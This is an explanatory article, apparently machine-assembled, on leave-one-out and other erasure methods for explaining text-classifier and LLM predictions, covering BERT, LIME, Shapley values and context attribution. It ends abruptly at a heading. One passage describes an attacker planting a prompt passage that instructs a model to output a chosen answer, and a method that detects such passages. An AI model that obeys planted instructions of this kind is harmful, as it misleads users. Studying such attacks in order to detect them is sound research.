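# Leave-one-out and erasure explanations of text classifiers, and the problem of ungrammatical inputs

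## Text classifiers and what it means to explain one prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was labelled negative. A common way to find out is to erase a word from the review, run the classifier again and take the change in its output as that word's importance. Researchers call this method leave-one-out when they erase the words one at a time. It is easy to understand and works on any classifier. But the remaining text is often ungrammatical or unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the output may change because of the damage to the text as well as the loss of the word's meaning.

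### From tokens to probabilities

Developers usually build a classifier by supervised learning. They collect a training set, a large number of texts already labeled correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a small film-review classifier that uses six features, such as how many positive words the review contains and whether it has an exclamation mark. The classifier multiplies each feature by its own weight, then adds the products and a constant. For their sample review, the total is 0.833.

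This total is the logit, the classifier's raw score. It can be any number, so the classifier converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. A logit of 0.833 becomes a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

A probability can also be converted back to log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2. With two labels, the logit in the example above is the log-odds of the positive label. Near certainty, the same change in log-odds changes the probability much less. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising them from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. The same change in the raw score can therefore look large or negligible as a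 change in probability, which matters when an explanation measures that change.

Neural classifiers learn their own features instead of using hand-picked ones. Much of the research on erasure uses BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token at the front. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds vectors that encode the token's position and, if the input has two texts, which one the token belongs to. A stack of layers (twelve in the smaller version) then updates each token's vector layer by layer, using the vectors of all the other tokens. The classification token's final vector serves as a summary of the whole text. Multiplying it by a table of learned weights gives one logit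 per label.

The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two labels, the log-odds of the first label equal its logit minus the logit of the second.

Generative language models can also classify text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, turned GPT-2 into a sentiment classifier by prompting it with a review and two options, A for negative and B for positive. They used only the logits for the tokens "A" and "B". Smaller specialised classifiers remain in use, largely because they are fast. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, counts BERT and its successors as one of five current families of quick decision models, and puts response times at 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models,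 compared with half a second to five seconds for a large generative model.

### Attribution for a single prediction

An attribution, or importance score, is a number that represents how much one word contributed to one prediction. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a negative film review that a neural network labelled positive. The review opens by calling Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and says that he can be hilarious, then warns that viewers will find none of this in the film. The explanation scored "funniest" and "hilarious" as important for the positive label, and ranked "disappointment" among the strongest words against it. It is fairly easy to guess from these scores that the praise for the actor outweighed the complaint about the film.

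For the six-feature classifier, we can read the attributions directly from the weights. Each positive word adds 2.5 to the logit whatever the other words are. A network like BERT has no fixed number for each word, because the vector for each word depends on all the words around it. Any attribution for a network is therefore an estimate, and different methods can disagree badly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to one BERT prediction about a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". One method gave that token the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier favoured certain names would have learned very little from these scores.

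Debugging of this kind is one of the main uses of word-level explanations. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". A developer who sees such a shortcut in an explanation can fix the data. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions medical diagnosis and judicial sentencing as areas where insight into a model's reasons has helped uncover flaws or biases.

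A more recent case comes from forensic linguistics, where investigators sometimes want to know which region the anonymous author of a threat or ransom note comes from. Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024), in *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, trained a German version of BERT to assign posts from Jodel, an anonymous social media app, to one of five regions: Austria, Switzerland and three parts of Germany. It was right about 48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. For each correctly classified post, they removed the words one at a time and kept the five whose removal lowered the classifier's score most. They pooled the results into a list of 100 words per region. The lists included recognisable regional items, such as "Matura", the Austrian word for a high-school diploma, but on average 14 percent of the entries were place names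 or related words. The idea is that an expert could compare such words with existing dialect research, or use them to explain the method to police and courts. The posts averaged 11.5 tokens, so removing one word often removed close to a tenth of the text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A linguist will probably think "Matura" belongs on the Austrian list. That is a judgment about the explanation's plausibility, which is how far it agrees with what people find reasonable. Its faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no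 part in the prediction.

A faithful explanation differs most clearly from one that readers find convincing when a classifier relies on something no sensible person would. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) studied a BERT classifier that sorts tweets into hate speech, offensive and non-toxic. They added up attribution scores over the tweets it misclassified and excluded words from a list of known hate terms. The highest-ranked tokens that remained included the full stop, the colon and the word "the". They then masked individual tokens to see whether the label changed. Masking a colon changed it in 11.1 percent of cases and masking an exclamation mark in 7.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random token. In the tweets where the colon determined the label, a faithful explanation has to give the colon a high score,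 but many readers would reject that explanation and prefer one that highlighted a rude word.

This evidence is limited because covering a token is itself a form of erasure, which may disturb the classifier. The comparison with random tokens helps, because covering those disturbs the input too, but losing a punctuation mark could still be unusually disruptive. Relying on punctuation also isn't always a mistake. In "You are late! Hurry up!", an example from *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), the exclamation marks convey part of the feeling.

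An explanation can help people without identifying the words that led to the prediction, so asking them whether it helps is not a sufficient check. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlighted tokens had anything to do with the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues include in their tests a comparison of the scores with words that human annotators marked as important, but they note that high agreement does not necessarily mean that the scores explain the model's predictions.

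A better option is to build a classifier whose reasons are known in advance. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3 percent of the training reviews, but swapping the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84 to 54 percent. An explanation of one of these new errors should point to the name, even if that looks odd. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) takes the same approach with classifiers that depend on particular articles, such as "a" or "the". These cases are artificial, though, and a method that finds a planted shortcut may still do poorly on the more complicated reasons behind an ordinary prediction.

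Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. This question matters for erasure methods because removing a word damages some sentences more than others.

### Training distribution and off-distribution input

The training distribution is the range of texts from which a classifier's training examples come, including how common each kind of text is. For example, training a classifier on film reviews corrects its outputs on thousands of sentences about plots, actors and jokes. An off-distribution input is unlike the training examples. Training doesn't directly set the classifier's output for such a text, but the classifier still produces one, because softmax always returns probabilities that add up to 1 and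 a standard classifier has no label for off-distribution text.

"Off-distribution" and "ungrammatical" are different properties, because text can be ungrammatical and still resemble the data a classifier was trained on. One tweet in the sentiment dataset that Atanasova and colleagues used begins "im soo boredim deffo missing my music channels". It contains several errors, including a missing space, but tweets often look like this, and a classifier trained on tweets has processed many similar ones. Similarly, "cheap flights berlin" is a fragment, but it is normal input for a classifier trained on search queries, nearly all of which are fragments.

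The sentence "The tenant shall give the landlord sixty days' written notice before vacating the premises" is grammatical, but it is far off-distribution for a film-review classifier. We can therefore learn little from the probability the classifier outputs for it.

Erasing a word can leave a sentence that is ungrammatical, rare, both or neither. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary review sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing "film" leaves "The was not good", which is ungrammatical and rare in most collections of reviews. An ungrammatical sentence is therefore a warning sign, but the explanation depends on whether the classifier's output on that sentence is still meaningful.

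### Masked language models and the datasets

BERT acquires its general knowledge of language during pre-training, before it learns any classification task. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained it on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15 percent of the tokens at random, and the model learns to predict each one from the words on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. Given "The acting was surprisingly" followed by a hidden word, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with words like "good" presumably near the top. Some proposed repairs for erasure use these predictions to fill the gap left by an erased word.

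The procedure replaces the word with a special mask token in 80 percent of the chosen positions, replaces it with a random token in 10 percent, and leaves it unchanged in the remaining 10 percent. Devlin and colleagues use this mixture because the mask token is common in pre-training but never appears in fine-tuning, the second and much shorter stage in which BERT learns a particular task from labelled examples. The mask token is also a popular replacement for an erased word. A fine-tuned classifier has therefore been trained on two distributions, and an input can resemble the data in one but not the other.

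Most of the experiments on erasure use a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | What the model receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A short text from a film review | Positive or negative sentiment |
| SNLI | Two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis | Whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither |
| e-SNLI | The same kind of sentence pairs, to which annotators have added the words that justify the label | The same three labels |
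| SQuAD | A question and a passage from Wikipedia | The stretch of the passage that answers the question |
| MultiRC | A passage, a question and a possible answer | Whether the answer is correct |

SQuAD differs from the other datasets because the model selects a stretch of text from the passage instead of a label from a fixed list. BERT gives each token in the passage one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, so an erasure experiment has to track the model's confidence in a particular stretch of text. The datasets also differ in input length. According to Bastings and colleagues, SST-2 inputs average about 20 tokens, while those in IMDB, another collection of film reviews, are roughly ten times as long, so removing one word disturbs an SST-2 input much more.

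An e-SNLI pair that Atanasova and colleagues reproduce shows that whether a sentence stays grammatical can depend on which word is erased. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", and the hypothesis, which contradicts it, is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Erasing "empty-handed" removes the contradiction and leaves a normal sentence, apart from a stray comma. Erasing "holds" from the premise leaves "An adult dressed in black a stick". A person can still guess the intended meaning, but the classifier's output won't necessarily reflect the same guess.

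## How leave-one-out scores each word

Leave-one-out (LOO) explains one prediction as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and record the predicted label and its probability.
2. Erase one word, leave the others in place and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new probability of the original label from the old one. The difference is the word's score.
4. Put the word back and do the same with the next word, until every word has a score.

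Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, give the formula

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without i)

where x is the text, y is the label the classifier predicts for the full text, and f(y | x) is the probability of that label. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was painfully dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Erasing "painfully" lowers this to 0.90, so "painfully" scores 0.05. Erasing "dull" leaves "The film was painfully" and lowers the probability to 0.40, so "dull" scores 0.55. The classifier would now predict positive, but the calculation still uses the probability of the negative label, because that is the prediction we want to explain.

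A negative score means erasing the word raised the probability of y, so the word counted against the prediction. With more than two labels, we can't tell from the score which of the other labels the word favoured. Erasing a word can mean deleting it or replacing it with a neutral stand-in, and this choice can change the scores.

### Probability, log-odds and relative change

Some researchers measure the drop in log-odds instead of probability. This is more informative when the classifier is nearly certain, because even a large change in log-odds then barely moves the probability.

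Within a single text, leave-one-out ranks the words in the same order whether it uses probability or log-odds. Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-odds. The choice of scale matters when comparing or averaging scores from different texts. The raw logit of a single label can produce a different ranking, because the label's probability also depends on the logits of the other labels.

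Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, use a relative change in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability. Their score for one text is

[log P(c | x) − log P(c | x without i)] / [−log P(c | x)]

where c is the correct label from the dataset. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but its tables follow this version.) Using the correct label instead of the predicted one makes the score a measure of how much a word helps the classifier get the answer right. If the classifier is wrong, the score no longer explains the label it chose.

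Dividing by the original log-likelihood also strongly affects the scores. If removing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the word scores 9.5. A drop from 0.60 to 0.30 is more than three times as large but gives a score of only 1.4, because the classifier was less confident to begin with.

### The cost, and a shortcut using gradients

A text with n words requires n + 1 runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one for each erasure. That is about 21 runs for a typical SST-2 input and around 200 for an IMDB review. A small classifier can do this quickly, especially since many of the shortened texts can be processed at once. Large models, long documents or thousands of predictions to explain require much more computation.

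Feng and colleagues avoid most of the computation with an approximation. The gradient measures how quickly the output would change if each number in a word's vector changed slightly. They multiply each number by its gradient and add the products to estimate how much the output would change if the vector shrank to zero. They can estimate this for every word with one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to calculate the gradients.

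The gradient estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the word's contribution shrinks to zero, which is often false. Suppose one word adds 4 to the logit and the rest of the text adds 1. Removing the word lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.731, a drop of 0.262. But the probability curve is almost flat at 0.993, so the gradient estimate is only 0.027, about a tenth of the true value. Feng and colleagues report that the gradient estimate selected the same words for removal as running the model on every erasure. However, they were removing the least important words, so this is little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for the most important ones.

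### From feature values to words

Explaining a prediction by removing one input at a time is older than its use on text. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a general method for explaining classifiers, in which a feature's contribution is the difference between the original prediction and the average prediction when that feature takes other values. Averaging suits tabular data because a classifier that expects a patient's age usually can't run without one, but a word can simply be deleted from a text.

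Li and colleagues applied erasure to neural networks for language, erasing individual numbers within word vectors, units inside the network and whole words. For the word experiments, they trained three recurrent networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection behind SST-2, using its five grades from very negative to very positive. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary. The simplest of the three classified 45.3 percent of sentences correctly. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has learned gates that control what the summary keeps, reached 50.1 percent, and an LSTM that reads in both directions reached 52.6 percent.

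Li and colleagues then averaged each word's score over all the test examples containing it. The words with the highest scores were mostly ones a person would choose, such as "masterpiece", "dreadful" and "pathetic". Scores were much higher for the two-way LSTM than for the simple network. "Worst" scored 7.7 compared with 1.0, and "disaster" scored 3.7 compared with 0.02. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates make LSTMs better at focusing on sentiment words. But the formula may explain part of the gap. It divides the drop in log-likelihood by a number that is smaller for a more confident model, so the same drop produces a higher score.

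Negative scores were useful for finding errors. A negative score here means the classifier does better without the word, so Li and colleagues listed the words with the most negative scores for the two-way LSTM. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, with a score of −0.82. The lowest possible score is −1, which would mean that erasing the word removed the whole error. If the correct label had started with a probability of 0.10, a score of −0.82 would mean that erasing "bonehead" raised it to 0.66.

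Similarly, "shame" was misleading in a positive review that used it to describe the film's subject, "enjoying" was misleading in "i should be enjoying this", and "revelatory" was misleading in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. These examples suggest that the network relied on a word's usual sentiment and often failed to account for how the sentence changed it. To address this, a developer could collect more training examples of irony and concession.

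Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Trying every combination is impossible for a review of 120 words, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to decide whether to keep or remove each word. If the label changed, the model received a reward of 1 divided by the number of words removed. Otherwise it received nothing. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing encouraged it to remove whole phrases.

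They tested this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. In the sample reviews they show, the search usually removed phrases about the relevant aspect. But they didn't measure how often the search found the smallest set, and one of the two classifiers they explained chose the correct rating for rooms, out of five, only 29.8 percent of the time.

### Two cases where single erasures mislead

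LOO can give misleading scores even when every shortened text is perfectly normal. Two invented classifiers show how.

The first classifier predicts whether a review is positive. Its logit is −1, plus 4 if the review contains "brilliant" or "superb". A review with both words has a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.953. If we remove "brilliant", the probability stays at 0.953 because "superb" is still there. The same happens if we remove "superb", so LOO scores both words 0, even though the prediction depends entirely on them. If we remove both, the probability falls to 0.269.

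The second classifier handles negation. Its logit for the negative label is 0 if the review doesn't contain "good", −2 if it contains "good" without "not", and 2 if it contains "not good". The probability that "not good" is negative is therefore 0.881. Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.119, so "not" scores 0.762. Removing "good" lowers it to 0.5, so "good" scores 0.381. According to LOO, "good" supports the negative label. This is true in this phrase, because "not" has nothing to reverse without "good". But a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "good" as a negative word, when a review containing only "good" has a 0.119 probability of being negative.

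Redundancy is also common outside toy examples. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model asked when a television series will return. One passage in its prompt gives the date, and another, planted by an attacker, instructs the model to output the same date. Removing either passage alone may barely change the probability of the answer, so LOO could miss the attack. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three AI agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. LOO gives each agent 0, while an equal split would give each about 4.7.

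### Erasing several words at once

The simplest response is to erase groups of words. Removing "brilliant" and "superb" together gives the pair a score of 0.684, and removing the phrase "not good" gives it a score of 0.381 for the negative label. Both results are easy to understand. Searching for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label would also find both "brilliant" and "superb". But it is hard to know which groups to try, because a 20-word review has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets.

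LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each shortened text and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model gives each word a weight, which serves as the explanation, and predicts the output by adding up the weights of the words that remain. Many versions of LIME give more influence to samples closer to the original text, and some push small weights to zero so that only a few words get a score.

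Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this approach to explain classifiers. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all subsets R of the other words:

φ(i) = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R and i) − v(R)]

Here v(R) is the classifier's output when only the words in R are present, |R| is the number of words in R, and n is the number of words in the text. Equivalently, one can start with an empty text, add the words in a random order, record how much adding word i changes the output, and average over all the orders. The number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders. *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, the description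 of an R package that includes both early methods, notes that the 2008 method is fast but can miss explanations that the model expresses redundantly, while the 2010 method is slower because it samples from all subsets.

For the two toy classifiers, Shapley values and a basic version of LIME (all subsets weighted equally and no weights pushed to zero) give the same results:

| Word | LOO | LIME and Shapley | Removing both words |
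|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0 | 0.342 | 0.684 |
| "superb" | 0 | 0.342 | 0.684 |
| "not" | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| "good" | 0.381 | 0 | 0.381 |

"Brilliant" raises the probability by 0.684 if it is added before "superb" and doesn't change it if added after, so its average contribution is 0.342. Averaging solves the redundancy problem but works less well for negation. "Good" lowers the probability of the negative label by 0.381 when it is added first and raises it by 0.381 when it is added after "not". The two effects cancel, so the word scores 0 and a reader might think that the classifier ignores it, although it matters a lot in both cases.

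A linear model also can't represent redundancy, even if its weights look sensible. In the first toy example, the weights add up to a predicted probability of 1.12 for the full review, which is impossible. Fitting log-odds instead avoids impossible probabilities, but the predictions are still off by 1 in log-odds for each of the four possible versions of the review.

Both methods also depend on texts with far more words missing than LOO does. LOO removes one word from a 20-word review, while LIME removes ten on average if it keeps or removes each word with equal probability. Only about one LIME sample in 50,000 would then have at most one word missing. Shapley values give equal total weight to every subset size, so for a 20-word review the comparison that LOO uses gets only a twentieth of the weight, as does the comparison between an empty text and the word on its own. Removing about half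 the words from one of the sentences in Li and colleagues' list could leave "but revelatory by williams". The classifier's training data may contain very few texts like this, so the scores depend heavily on outputs that training did little to correct.

Giving more weight to samples near the original text reduces this problem but brings back the problem with LOO. If LIME used only texts with at most one word missing, its weights would equal the LOO scores, and "brilliant" and "superb" would both score 0 again.

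### Cheaper scores for long prompts

Large language models have made the amount of computation LOO needs a more pressing problem. People often give a model several documents along with a question, and want to know which parts of the documents led to the answer. Identifying those parts is called context attribution. The usual approach is to keep the model's answer fixed, remove one sentence or passage from the documents, and measure how much less likely that answer becomes. A prompt with 98 sentences requires 99 runs, each of which may involve billions of calculations.

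Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use a version of LIME in *ContextCite*. They remove random sets of sentences, with every subset equally likely, and fit a linear model to the log-odds of the answer. They found that most statements depend on only a few sentences, so they also push small weights to zero, which lets the fit work with fewer runs. In one example with 98 sentences, they needed only 32 runs. In their tests on question answering and summarisation, 32 runs consistently matched or outperformed LOO and three other methods. Part of the evaluation measured how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences, which favours a method fitted to that kind of data.

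Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept LOO and made it faster by combining several shortcuts:

- The program stores calculations for the part of the prompt before the removed passage, because they don't change. This saves about half the work in theory and made the process about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- It removes whole paragraphs first, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores.
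- A smaller model from the same family calculates the scores, either for the whole prompt or to decide which passages the large model should check.

The paragraph shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On one question-answering dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Together, the shortcuts made LOO more than 300 times faster in some settings.

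Liu and colleagues measured success mainly by how well the fast scores identified the passages with unusually high exact LOO scores. This shows that the approximation is good, but not that LOO found the right passages. If two paragraphs contain the same answer, removing either one may change very little, and the program could discard both in the first step.

Wang and colleagues use a similar search to speed up methods that handle redundancy better. Their system divides the prompt into groups of passages and scores each group with a method such as Shapley values. It then keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats the process until only single passages remain. It also averages only the largest contributions of each passage (for example, the top 20 percent), because a passage may matter only when another one is present. In one test, it found 89 percent of the malicious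 passages that an attack had inserted. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to remove unhelpful passages from prompts, reports that LOO is less accurate but reasonable when computing power is limited.

Other recent work reduces the number of runs further. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each new set of passages based on earlier results, and report up to 30 percent fewer runs without losing quality. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each token's vector draws on the others. Once the model has produced its answer, calculating the scores takes less than half as long as a single run, while erasure methods need at least 32 runs for similar performance.

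Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the LOO scores with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They turn down random mixtures of tokens slightly, measure how fast the output changes, and use these rates to estimate the effect of removing each token completely. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, and they prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the more complicated interactions between tokens are small. The only test so far used 12 short passages and a model with 1 billion parameters. Liaw and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that removing each passage in turn may be faster at this size.

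These speed improvements don't fix LOO's problem with redundancy, which can also affect other uses of the scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses LOO to tell whether a model took information from its prompt or had already learned it. If a passage's share of the positive scores is below average, the method treats its content as already learned. But if two passages repeat the same fact, both could score close to zero, and the method could wrongly treat both as unnecessary.

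### Stating what a score explains

Attribution is more ambiguous for a model that generates text than for a classifier, because a generator produces a series of tokens rather than one label, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning until researchers state five things: the quantity they are explaining (such as a logit or a probability), what they hold fixed, which part of the output they are explaining, how the model generates its output, and which parts of the input can receive a score.

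In one of Nguyen's examples, a model summarising a document invents a fact, and an attribution method gives most of the credit for the false word to the words the model wrote just before it. The scores only show which tokens helped predict the next one. A developer who concludes from them that the document had nothing to do with the error commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer needs to hold the model's earlier words fixed and score only the document.

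To measure the effect, Nguyen scored a language model's answers to 120 short questions. On average, 29 percent of the attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25 percent to the question, and most of the rest to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the earlier tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Switching between the logit, the probability and its logarithm also changed the rankings considerably, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

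All these experiments used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so the numbers don't apply directly to erasure. In particular, switching from probability to log-probability can't reorder LOO scores for a single output. But erasure still requires choosing which words to score and which to hold fixed, even with ordinary classifiers. For an SNLI pair, for example, someone could erase words from both sentences or only from the hypothesis. If they do the latter, we can't tell from the explanation whether the classifier used a word in the premise.

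## What the classifier receives when a word is erased

Researchers erase words in several ways, and each gives the classifier a different input. BERT and most current language models are transformers, which compute each token's vector partly from the vectors of other tokens, so erasing one word can change the vectors of all the others.

The table shows how eight erasures change the second sentence of the review "The cast is superb. The ending was not worth the wait."

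| Operation | Second sentence as the classifier receives it | Positions of later tokens | Similar inputs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | The ending was worth the wait. | Move forward by one | Common |
| Delete "was" | The ending not worth the wait. | Move forward by one | Occasional, in informal writing |
| Zero vector for "not" | The ending was (zeros) worth the wait. | Unchanged | None |
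| Padding token for "not" | The ending was (padding) worth the wait. | Unchanged | Only at the end of a text, and hidden |
| Unknown token for "not" | The ending was (unknown) worth the wait. | Unchanged | Rare |
| Mask token for "not" | The ending was (mask) worth the wait. | Unchanged | Common in pre-training, absent from fine-tuning |
| Block attention to "not" | The ending was (hidden) worth the wait. | Unchanged | None in the middle of a text |
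| Delete the first sentence | The ending was not worth the wait. | Move forward by five | Common |

Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, while deleting "was" breaks the grammar but leaves an obvious complaint.

### Deletions, stand-ins and blocked attention

When a word is deleted, every later token moves up to fill the gap, so BERT adds a different position vector to each of them. In the example, "worth" takes the position that "not" had. In an SNLI pair, deleting a word from the premise also shifts the whole hypothesis. Neither of BERT's training stages involves deliberately deleting words, so the only training sentences with missing words are those whose writers left them out.

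Stand-ins keep the length and positions the same, but the other tokens still draw on the erased position, so the stand-in's vector affects theirs. There are four common choices:

- A zero vector replaces the numbers that represent the word, usually with the position vector still added. No training text produces such a vector. The gradient shortcut that Feng and colleagues use estimates the effect of this operation, although their formula for leave-one-out deletes the word.
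- A padding token normally fills up short texts so that a program can process them together with longer ones. It comes at the end, and an attention mask (a list of the positions the network may use) hides it. A visible padding token in the middle of a sentence is new to the classifier.
- An unknown token represents characters that the vocabulary can't express. BERT can build most rare words from smaller pieces, so it seldom needs this token.
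- A mask token is familiar to BERT from pre-training but not from fine-tuning.

The labels that papers give to erasure methods can be misleading. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) tests a version of leave-one-out labelled "zero" that inserts the padding token. Researchers also have to decide how to erase a word that consists of several tokens. Replacing a three-token word with one mask token moves the rest of the text two positions earlier.

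Blocking attention to a word leaves it in the input but stops the other tokens from attending to it. Attention weights add up to 1, so the remaining tokens share the weight that the word would have received. For BERT, this is the same as deletion except that the later tokens keep their original positions. During fine-tuning, the attention mask normally hides only padding at the end, so the classifier has not been trained on inputs with a hidden position in the middle.

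Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared these operations in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a successor with a different pre-training procedure, on SNLI and SST-2. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Every operation removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and for RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. But even removing 20 percent takes about four words from a typical SST-2 text, so the results may not apply to removing just one.

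Deletion may do more damage than masking partly because it leaves no sign of where a word is missing. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) erased function words, such as "the" and "of", and measured how well language models could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Deleting the words lowered performance more than masking them did.

### Prompted language models

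Large generative models learn to predict the next token, and most have no mask token. A developer who can only send text to the model through a company's server can either delete the word or replace it with visible text. With access to the model itself, the developer can also replace the word's embedding with a zero vector, substitute a padding token or block attention to the word.

Researchers have tried most of these options. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced words with "UNKWORDS" in medical exam questions given to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaced words in questions about images with the padding token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocked attention, because deletion would change the positions and require tokenizing the text again. *Probabilistic Attribution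 For Large Language Models* (2026) kept the position but treated its token as unknown, so it could be any token in the vocabulary.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace words in the inputs to 50 open models with a chosen token. Their method needs the model's output for every possible combination of replaced words. One of their examples has 13 words in the question and answer options, which makes 8,192 versions, including one in which all 13 words are replaced.

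A visible string like "UNKWORDS" isn't neutral, because the model processes it as part of the text, possibly as several tokens. It also shows that something is missing, which deletion does not. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed omissions and false alarms. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by 35.7 percent on average in the three models tested this way. These models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better without placeholders.

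Fu and colleagues suggest that attention has trouble with gaps because a deleted word leaves no token to attend to. Whether or not this is the cause, deletion compares the original text with one that never contained the word, while a placeholder compares it with one that visibly has a word missing. An uncertain prediction might be reasonable for the text with the placeholder but not for the text with the word deleted.

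### How unusual the altered texts are

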